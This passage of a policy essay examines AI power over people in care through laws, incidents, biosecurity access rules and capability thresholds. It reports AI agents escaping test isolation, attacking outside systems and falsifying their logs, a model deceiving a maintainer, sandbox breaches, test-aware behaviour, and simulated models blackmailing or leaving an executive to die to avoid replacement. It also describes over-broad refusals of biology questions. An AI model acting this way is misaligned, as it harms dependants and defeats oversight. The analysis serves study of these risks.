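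The Illinois ban may backfire, because it stops a company from offering a carefully tested therapy chatbot as therapy, while people in distress can still confide in a general chatbot that nobody has marketed or tested for that purpose. Utah instead allows mental health chatbots, but the company must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, may not sell what users tell it, and faces limits on using their conversations to target advertising. Utah's rules are the closest of these to a duty of loyalty.

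New York and California regulate AI companions more generally. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Companies must also remind users at least every three hours of continued use that the companion isn't human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement on suicide and lets people harmed by a breach sue for at least $1,000 per violation. It also requires companies to remind users they know are children to take breaks, and to have measures to prevent sexually explicit content for those users.

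These laws address suicide, deception and harm to children, the dangers legislators had heard most about. California gives children extra protection but gives nothing comparable to adults with dementia, who may be just as easy to mislead. New York's reminders cover these adults, but a person with dementia may forget one long before the next is due.

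## Have AI systems used such access against people?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI system deliberately using its control over someone's medicine, doors or water supply to harm them. People have misused such controls, and AI agents have broken into the computers of organisations unrelated to their tasks. Some chatbots have misled vulnerable users, though apparently without intending to hurt them. The most direct evidence that a model might let someone die to protect its own goals comes from a simulation.

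The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Few AI systems have had control of drugs or valves so far, and a care home that found a resident oddly drowsy would probably suspect a nurse or a software fault rather than a deliberate act by the AI. The FDA collects reports of harm from medical devices, but it doesn't regulate many of the AI systems that people rely on.

### Abuse by people who hold the controls

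The clearest cases of someone using home devices against a person living there involve human abusers and devices with little or no AI. Nellie Bowles of the *New York Times* described several in *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (2018). One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it, and another's front door code changed every day. Partners or former partners were controlling such devices from their phones. An AI agent would save an abuser time and effort, but unlike these devices, it might refuse to help.

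Criminals have used AI against institutions that look after people. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demanded money not to publish it. The intruder was a human misusing AI, and the theft was a serious threat to patients' privacy, but the criminal wasn't trying to control their treatment.

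The lawsuit over nH Predict is closer to the case of the old woman whose home an AI agent runs, because UnitedHealthcare already had power over the patients whose care it stopped paying for. The plaintiffs have not proved their allegations. If they do, the insurer will be at fault, because the program only produced an estimate and people decided how to use it.

### Two deaths after conversations with chatbots

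In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman flirted with him, told him it was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to meet it and died of his injuries.

The same month, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, had killed himself that April. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the allegation is true, the chatbot weakened one of the boy's other sources of help, as a controlling carer might.

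Both cases involve misconduct by a model, at least in the sense that a human carer who did the same would be in serious trouble. But neither is evidence that the model had a plan. A system trained to play a character or keep a conversation going could do the same without any goal that conflicted with the user's, and Meta had chosen the flirtatious persona. Neither chatbot controlled anything in the user's home. Conversation alone was enough to do harm, because Wongbandue couldn't easily tell that he was being deceived and Raine was already in despair.

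### Agents that broke into real systems

Cybersecurity tests provide the strongest evidence that AI systems will exceed their permitted access without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages and eventually attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

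OpenAI let METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. Many of those that started looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by accident. They worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed an automated grader would also check how they had got them. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat.

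Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found successful, small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This matters for care because a hospital investigating an overdose will rely on the pump's log, which is poor evidence if the system under investigation can rewrite it.

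The investigation had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. But the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and they had so much material that they left much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their account of the motive is therefore less certain than the break-in itself. The incident is good evidence of unauthorised access by AI systems, but not of harm to dependants, because nobody at Hugging Face relied on the agents involved.

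A second incident that month involved deceiving a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

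Mythos 5 tried to get past a safeguard by deceiving the maintainer who operated it. The maintainer was a stranger to the model, but the case is relevant to care because many protections for people in care also depend on a human who can be deceived, such as a nurse who approves a dose. Under Pettit's definition, misrepresenting someone's options interferes with their choice.

Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that models from another company, OpenAI, had also attacked real targets in the institute's tests. OpenAI disclosed two further escapes on the day the institute published its findings, according to Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*.

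Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In each, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. However, an earlier and much smaller search had missed one of the four incidents. The transcripts also came largely from testing and training, so the search provides little evidence about hospitals or homes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September cites the incidents as the reason for raising its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

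### Cheating on a task and seeking power

These tests differ from care in two ways that make their results look worse than ordinary use would. The developers or testers had asked the agents to hack something, and they had usually removed safeguards that customers' models have. An agent that manages a pill dispenser isn't asked to hack anything, and its makers would presumably leave the safeguards on.

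The agents also seem to have acted more to get a result than to gain power. METR (2026) reported in June, before the July incidents, that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. It knew of no agent outside an artificial scenario that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

This should lower the fear of an AI carer that sets out to rule a household, but it does much less to rule out one that cheats. Suppose a nursing home judges its system by how few residents fall. The surest way to prevent falls is to keep people in their chairs. If the home also scores the system on quiet nights, sedating residents will improve its score. Human staff, who can at least see the resident's face, have already sedated residents for convenience. The agents in July were trying to satisfy a grader that they couldn't see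 and had misunderstood, and an AI carer might misunderstand what its employer wants in much the same way.

### Users who hand over their judgement

A person can also lose control of their life gradually, without anyone abusing them or an AI system disobeying instructions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential". The examples in the last column of this table are invented.

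| Form | What the researchers looked for | How it might look in care |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could leave the user with false beliefs | A chatbot agrees with a lonely man that his neighbours are plotting against him |
| Value judgement distortion | The user lets the AI make moral judgements for them | A woman asks whether her daughter is selfish and adopts the answer |
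| Action distortion | The user lets the AI take or script personal decisions | A resident breaks with an old friend by sending a message she didn't write |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness, the subjects people in care would be most likely to raise. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the risk of disempowerment was generally greater when users showed signs of vulnerability.

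In some conversations, users addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others had it write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send them, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. A few later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. The number of people harmed could be well below the number flagged. It could be higher in some respects, since the tool analyzed single conversations and the effects of relying on an AI can build up over months. The two lead researchers worked for Anthropic when the study came out, and the company had an interest in low rates, but they also published findings unfavorable to its product. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with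 moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. In a separate experiment, a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

This is a problem for anyone who assumes that a satisfied user is safe. Courts in England and Wales may now accept contentment as consent to confinement in some cases, and a carer could cite a resident's excellent ratings of an AI companion as evidence that she was happy with how she lived, even though she might have rated it highest where she had given up the most control.

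The share of flagged conversations in users' feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know whether the models became worse, people came to trust them more, or a different mix of users was sending feedback.

Their definition also leaves out much of this kind of power. People count as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. The researchers say even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense. So a resident who knows the system has locked her in, and hates it, might not count as disempowered. Pettit would call her dominated even before the system locked the door. The definition also excludes most loss of skill, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars once you have GPS, so the possible decline among the Polish colonoscopists would count only if it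 affected how well people could understand the world or act on their values.

### Persuasion by chatbots

An operator could tell a chatbot to push users towards a view, with or without their knowledge, even if they hadn't chosen to defer to it. That would be human misuse, and current models are persuasive enough to make it a real concern.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and Grok the least.

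A chatbot in a care home would have more chances to persuade than an advertisement does. A resident who wants to go home may bring it up every morning, and she can't easily check what the system tells her about her health or her family's wishes. But people usually know much more about their own lives than about politics, so they may be harder to persuade about them. Experiments on political issues can't show which effect is stronger.

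Persuasion is less sinister when it is open, because the person knows they are being persuaded and can argue back or ask someone else. But a resident with dementia may be unable to do either.

### A simulated emergency

In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether AI models would use such access against people. They had 16 leading models from several companies each handle email for a simulated business. Each model received a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry, then learned from the emails that the business was about to replace it or had adopted a conflicting goal. The researchers had also planted something the model could use in response.

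In the main scenario, the models found evidence that the executive planning to replace them was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, the models did not misbehave. Telling the models not to endanger people or exploit personal information reduced the blackmail but didn't end it.

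Another scenario more closely resembles the care cases. The executive was trapped in a server room with dangerous heat and too little oxygen, and the building had automatically alerted the emergency services. The model could cancel that alert. It had been told that this power was meant for false alarms and that using it in a real emergency would lead to deaths. Most of the models were still willing to cancel the alert and leave the executive to die. A home monitor has the same power over an old woman who has fallen, because it determines whether anyone learns of the fall.

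The researchers agreed that the setting was contrived. They called the emergency scenario extremely so and thought that nobody would currently give a model such a role. The emails put the threat, the conflict and the means of retaliation close together and left the model few other options. A model trained on many thrillers might have just continued the story. The researchers had also seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

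The objection means that the percentages can't be read as forecasts. A model that blackmails people in 96% of runs of a scenario designed to invite blackmail might do so in one real conversation in ten million, or in none. The objection is less damaging to the weaker claim that models of that period could understand that an action would kill someone and still take it to serve a goal. The study is the only item here that shows a model sacrificing a person who depended on it, but it is also the furthest from real life. A care home in late 2026 would also be using successors to the models tested.

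### Late 2026 tests

Those successors break the rules less often in at least one kind of test. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The figure was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, the model in the British incident.

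Like the break-ins, these results concern misconduct by a model. The fall from 39% is large, and it suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away once they look for it. But 3.1% would still be too high for a system that met such opportunities often. If each opportunity carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one breach in 100 of them would be

$$1 - 0.969^{100} \approx 0.96$$

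Real opportunities would probably be less tempting than the ones Anthropic built, so this is an upper-end illustration and not a prediction.

It is also hard to know whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

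Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model suspected a test in 90% of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios. Write $r_s$ for the rate of breaches when it suspects a test and $r_u$ for the rate when it doesn't. Then

$$0.031 = 0.9\,r_s + 0.1\,r_u$$

If the model never broke the rules while suspicious, $r_s$ would be zero and $r_u$ would be 31%. If suspicion made no difference, both would be 3.1%. We can't tell from the overall rate which case is nearer the truth, and the gap between the two values of $r_u$ widens the more often a model suspects a test.

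Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour either. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. In the British incident, suspicion seems to have made the model's behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations and found that the model frequently argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. A model that reasons like this could treat a real resident's cries for help as part of a test.

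Mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model has said it thinks the situation is simulated.

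## Which AI capabilities are withheld, and by what test?

Developers can withhold some of a model's abilities if they fear what it could do or what people could do with it. They can leave dangerous material out of its training data, block certain answers, or reserve the full model for vetted customers. Governments can also forbid particular uses, whoever built the system. In the United States, developers of biological models make most of these choices themselves, partly because the July 2026 pathogen policy exempts purely computational research, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports. Developers have mainly been trying to prevent epidemics and cyberattacks. The rules that come closest to protecting people in care govern how AI is used, and the strongest of them are European.

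### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The developers of two biological AI models deliberately left data on viruses out of training. They trained ESM3, which designs proteins, without viral proteins, and Evo 2, which predicts the effects of mutations and generates new DNA, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

The models became worse at virology, as intended. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses and that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans, but it doesn't quantify either loss. Vaccine researchers lose the same abilities as a bioterrorist would. They used models of this kind during the Covid pandemic to predict which variants would escape immunity.

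Several of the same researchers restored part of what Evo 2 had lost by training it further on the kind of data that had been excluded. They then measured its perplexity, or how poorly it predicts new sequences. (A model guessing at random among DNA's four letters would score 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1.) Its perplexity fell on human viruses absent from its training data, and it became better at predicting which forms of the Covid virus escape immunity. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call the recovered ability modest, but conclude that filtering data isn't enough by itself.

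Filtering still matters because many biological models are free to download. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. A developer that has published a model can no longer block its answers or turn users away, so the best remaining protection is that the data that were filtered out are hard to get.

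More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels":

| Level | Data, in outline | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
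| 2 | Data linking viruses to traits such as host range, for families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Data on spread, severity, immune escape and resistance to treatment, for families likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a secure computing service, sending their code to the data and taking away only results that someone had checked. The scheme covers only newly created data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. It would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, much as American officials kept the Covid virus off the select agent list.

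The levels are based on the assumption that data about what a virus does is more dangerous than its genetic sequence, which Bloomfield and colleagues admit may be wrong. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach improves, much of the risk would come from level 1 data, which many more people could use.

A similar scheme for care is hard to imagine. A model trained on no text about sedatives couldn't warn a nurse about an overdose, and one trained on nothing about persuasion would be a poor companion for a frightened patient.

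### Blocking the answers

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology because it believed the model could give a weapon-maker abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests and answers for blocked content. When a classifier detects some, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead.

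Good and bad requests are hard to tell apart. To develop captopril, a blood pressure drug, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. Anyone with bad intentions can describe their work as drug development.

In August Anthropic retrained the classifiers with more detailed rules on harmless requests, which cut biology diversions by about 85% in its tests. By its later standard, most of the original blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic had expected to block too much and thought this was better than delaying the whole model by weeks or months. It did at least narrow its broad block within months, which NIH did not do with its 2025 suspensions.

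Fable still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says professional biologists can't yet rely on it. The safeguards affect performance much less in other fields. On one test of scientific research tasks, the November version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6%, while the same model without the strong safeguards scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

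The August update also let through more of the questions that carers ask about symptoms, test results and clinical decisions. For example, a nurse might ask how much of a sedative an 85-year-old can safely take. A careful nurse and one who wants to sedate the patient for a quiet night would word the question identically. The model might refuse if the second nurse gave that reason, but the classifiers screen for weapons, and blocking the question would hurt patients more often than it protected them.

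### Choosing the customers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If Fable's safeguards hinder their work, scientists and security teams can ask for looser ones through the same verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic developed its access programme for life scientists with the US government, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*.

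This arrangement is called tiered access, and OpenAI has its own version. OpenAI's *Request access* invites eligible institutions to apply for a research preview of GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model. To qualify, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), customers must be trying to improve human health, do legitimate research, and have strong security and governance. A separate tier, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use the company's general models for biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with good purposes.

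Vetting customers resembles select agent licensing, except that a private company sets the criteria. It is a sensible answer to the captopril problem, because an applicant's laboratory, employer and security are better evidence of their purpose than the wording of a question. It works less well against insiders, who can get around verification and monitoring, as Chan and colleagues point out.

In care, whoever has the most power over a dependant is usually an insider in this sense. A hospital group or a chain of nursing homes would pass any reasonable check on its identity, purpose and security. Vetting could keep a criminal away from the old woman's locks and pill dispenser, but the company that runs them would pass.

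As a condition of access, Anthropic by default keeps what customers send to Fable and Mythos for 30 days to monitor for misuse. This might help her, because someone outside the care company would hold a record that an operator can't quietly edit. But 30 days is short when abuse may take a year to come to light, and Anthropic is developing an option to store the data on the customer's own systems. Patients may also have good reasons for not wanting a distant software company to hold their medical details.

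Restricting who can use a service can also endanger people who rely on it. Access to Mythos 5 stopped for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations after the government lifted export controls and approved the move. A hospital that relied on such a model for night cover would have had to manage without it.

### Forbidding the use

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts how people use AI. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies when the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Companies that break either ban face fines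 of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose a talking companion tells a widow with dementia that it will be lonely if she visits her daughter. She stays at home for months, her health declines, and she keeps paying the subscription. The Act would probably prohibit this even if nobody planned it, because the ban covers harmful distortion of a person's behavior, whether that is the system's objective or only its effect. The rule can cover both a company that misuses an AI system and a system that has learned to manipulate without being told to. The Act's preamble adds that harm may accumulate over time.

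However, both bans are about steering people, which is only part of a carer's power. In Pettit's terms, they deal mainly with misrepresenting someone's options. A system that locks the widow's door removes an option without distorting her decisions. The preamble also allows lawful medical treatment with the consent of the patient or a legal representative, and that representative may be the person the widow needs protection from.

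The Act's "high-risk" class covers more of these cases. It includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, AI that decides who is eligible for public benefits and healthcare, and AI that ranks emergency calls. It also includes AI in many products that already need an outside safety check, such as some medical devices. Suppliers must assess risks, keep logs and design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it. But a home monitor or companion that is not a medical device could fall outside the class, unless it does something else the class covers, such as reading emotions from a face or voice.

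These duties have not started. The first were due on 2 August 2026 and the rest a year later. Six days before the first deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force, moving the listed uses, such as water supply and benefits, to 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Until the duties start, the EU can't use the Act to make a company build in a stop button, though it can punish one for manipulating a resident.

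AI companies also restrict use through their terms. In 2025, Anthropic's usage policy required businesses that offer medical guidance to consumers to have a qualified professional review it and to disclose that AI was involved. OpenAI's policy from October of that year barred customers from automating high-stakes medical, insurance or infrastructure decisions without human review. These clauses directly address power over dependants, but they are contracts between two companies, so a patient may never hear of them and probably couldn't enforce them.

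### From pathogen rules to AI capabilities

Before a developer can filter data or block answers, someone has to define what is dangerous. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) took their definition from pathogen policy. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, they started with the experimental outcomes that the US policy of May 2024 had marked for review. There were nine for dual-use research and four for potential pandemic pathogens. For each one, they described what an AI model would have to do to bring it about, as in these examples:

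| Outcome that triggers review of an experiment | Matching AI capability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen spreads more easily | Designing traits that help it spread, or modelling how they would evolve |
| A pathogen resists treatment | Designing genes or proteins that confer resistance |
| A toxin becomes more toxic, or is new | Designing toxic molecules |
| A population becomes more susceptible | Designing agents that affect particular groups, such as an age group |
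| Someone creates or obtains a pandemic pathogen | Guiding the laboratory work, or helping to avoid checks on DNA orders |

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* focuses on capabilities rather than a list of pathogens because a list would miss new pathogens. A list would also be a poor guide to a model's uses. In the paper's example, a model that can design antibodies against influenza could also help a virus attach to human cells.

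When Pannu and colleagues wrote, scientists had fully demonstrated only one capability on the list, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. AI models have since designed working viruses that infect bacteria, but Chan and colleagues found no published case of a laboratory making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI.

Pannu and colleagues want developers to test for these capabilities before release, with thresholds and responses set in advance. They would put capabilities that could start a pandemic first, and rank toxins and non-contagious germs lower because their damage is "self-limited". They acknowledge that this departs from ordinary biosafety, which focuses more on smaller, more common accidents. The ranking makes sense for biological weapons, but it also means that the list reflects how harm is measured in pathogen policy. The list includes designing a toxin that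 affects old people, as a threat to a population, but not using a familiar drug to keep one old person quiet.

### What the company thresholds measure

The largest developers publish frameworks that set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or withhold a model. Early thresholds were mostly based on "uplift", or how much more someone could do with the model than without it. Pannu and colleagues describe an Anthropic threshold that a model crossed if it raised people's accuracy on questions about biological weapons by 25% compared with using Google alone.

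OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. It addressed severe harm, which it defined as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To qualify for tracking, a harm also had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. The first version, from 2023, also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI later moved to its ordinary usage rules.

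Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It applies to models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Deciding whether to leave a care home has very high stakes for a resident, but the threshold also requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", and harm to one resident or one home would not meet that requirement.

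Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. It also examines "misalignment in high-stakes settings", meaning a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. This is the closest the report comes to discussing an AI carer that acts against the person it looks after. However, the argument is about catastrophic harm, and the report considers such harm less likely to come from customers' use, which includes use in hospitals and homes, than from use inside the company.

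Public rules set similar limits. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, but describes it as targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. A carer could commit any of these acts, but the law counts them as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than a billion dollars.

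None of these thresholds measures power over a dependant. Such power would meet one only if it affected very many people at once, or if the model had escaped its developers' control.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against users' basic interests, a rule close to a duty of loyalty. In a care home, though, the user may be the manager who types the instructions, not the resident whose medicine the system controls. Claude is supposed to consider other people's interests too, but the specific protections are for users.

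### The case for thinking only about mass harm

Evaluators can't test for every way a model might hurt someone, so Pannu and colleagues reasonably want them to start with the worst outcomes, such as pandemics.

Weapon-related abilities are also easier to test. Researchers can compare people who have a model with people who don't, although the results vary. In one randomised study of 153 novices, described by Chan and colleagues, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve success at laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. A matching test for care is much harder to define. The abilities that give a carer power are ordinary ones, such as knowing doses, remembering routines and talking kindly. Every good general model has them, so a threshold based on them would withhold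 every such model from everyone.

A developer also can't see most of what makes such abilities dangerous, because the danger depends largely on the model's access and the patient's reliance on it. The same model that harmlessly answers a student's question about morphine gains power over a patient when a hospital connects it to the pump. That is a strong reason to regulate the hospital, as the EU's high-risk rules eventually will, rather than the model.

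### The case against

Counting victims by incident can miss a large total harm when one model works in many homes. Suppose a care system runs in 500,000 homes, each with one dependant, and its bad decisions about medicine seriously injure one in 200 dependants a year. That would be 2,500 people a year, far more than most disasters kill or injure. Each incident would involve only one person, so none would be catastrophic under California's definition. A pathogen's harm would not escape a threshold in this way, because its victims infect one another and the outbreak becomes visible.

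Some of the relevant abilities belong to the model itself, and only its developer can measure them properly before release. They include how well it persuades, whether it deceives people to finish a task, and whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test. A nursing home cannot check any of these. Sharma and colleagues showed that this kind of harm can be measured by rating Claude conversations. A developer could run the same analysis on a new model before releasing it and set a maximum level of harm, at least for products sold to people in care.

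Current thresholds give dependants some indirect protection. A developer that finds a model scheming against its staff will presumably not sell it to hospitals, and the training that stops a model from breaking out of a sandbox may also make it a more obedient carer. But no threshold covers an operator who uses an obedient system's ordinary abilities against the people in its care.

The narrow focus therefore seems right for deciding whether to withhold a model from the public, since almost nothing about care would justify that. It is harder to defend for deciding what a customer may connect the model to. A biologist must explain who they are and what they are working on before Anthropic will let them use Mythos to study a virus. But a business that wants to put a general model in charge of medicine and door locks has no capability threshold to satisfy, and the developer's main conditions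 are those in its usage policy.

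## How would the life science tests judge an AI in a care home?

An invented example shows what might happen if a regulator used the life science tests to decide what an AI system may control in a care home.

Suppose a care home with 100 residents, some of them with dementia, wants to buy an AI system that would have permission to read residents' records, choose when they get their prescribed medicines, lock and unlock doors, and handle messages between residents and their families. Doctors would still write the prescriptions, but many prescriptions are marked "as needed", which would leave the timing of painkillers and sedatives to the system.

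### A list of forbidden outcomes

The American pathogen policy of July 2026 begins with a list of outcomes, such as making a germ more contagious. A version for care homes might forbid sedating residents, confining them, or isolating them from other people.

An inspector can use this list to judge quickly how the system handles messages. If the system can hold back a resident's letters for a week, the inspector doesn't need to ask why. The home can remove that function with almost no loss to the residents.

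The list works badly for medicines and doors. A sleeping tablet is supposed to sedate, and a locked front door may keep a confused man off a main road. Read literally, the list forbids both. The pathogen policy had the same problem with routine microbiology, so it includes a second condition about serious damage to society. In care, the second condition might be "against the resident's wishes and without medical need". But somebody would have to decide whether it applied to each resident, and the main reason for having a list was to avoid such decisions.

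The list also misses some kinds of control. A woman with Parkinson's disease may be unable to walk if her tablets come two hours late. A system that delayed them could keep her in her chair without sedating her or locking anything. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes a similar gap in the select agent rules, which cover whole genomes but not shorter "sequences of concern".

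Regulators would also have to keep the list up to date. The select agent rules require a review only every two years, but a supplier can change a care system's software overnight. According to *Pathogen Security*, the officials who chose the first 42 select agents considered whether anyone had already made a weapon from each one, how badly it affected people, how easily it spread and whether treatments existed. Most of those questions suit care too, since a regulator can ask who has abused a power before and how easily someone could undo the damage.

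### A review of each case

The alternative is to judge each use separately, as Chan and colleagues recommend for AI in biology. They want reviewers to consider a system's capabilities, intended use, safeguards and any safer alternatives before the work starts, and to keep reviewing it afterwards.

In the care home, the question about safer alternatives is probably the most useful. The system can translate a message or read it aloud without being able to delay it, so a reviewer should refuse the power to delay. An alarm that calls a nurse may work as well as a locked door during the day, when a nurse is close by, but it may not at night, when there are two staff for 100 people. So the reviewer could allow locks at night for a few named residents.

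Such a review would be slow. Three of the permissions could directly restrain or isolate someone, so a home with 100 residents would need 300 judgements. At half an hour each, they would take 150 hours, and some residents' health would change before the reviewer finished. The reviewer would also rely on the home's own records, much as the American panels relied on what applicants told them.

Officials may be reluctant to make these judgements at all. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) interviewed a senior official at a high-security laboratory for *Catching bugs*, their study of select agent licensing as a model for AI. Her impression was that regulators feared being liable for a poor risk assessment. If they use a checklist, they can blame the laboratory for not following it.

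### A ban on a purpose

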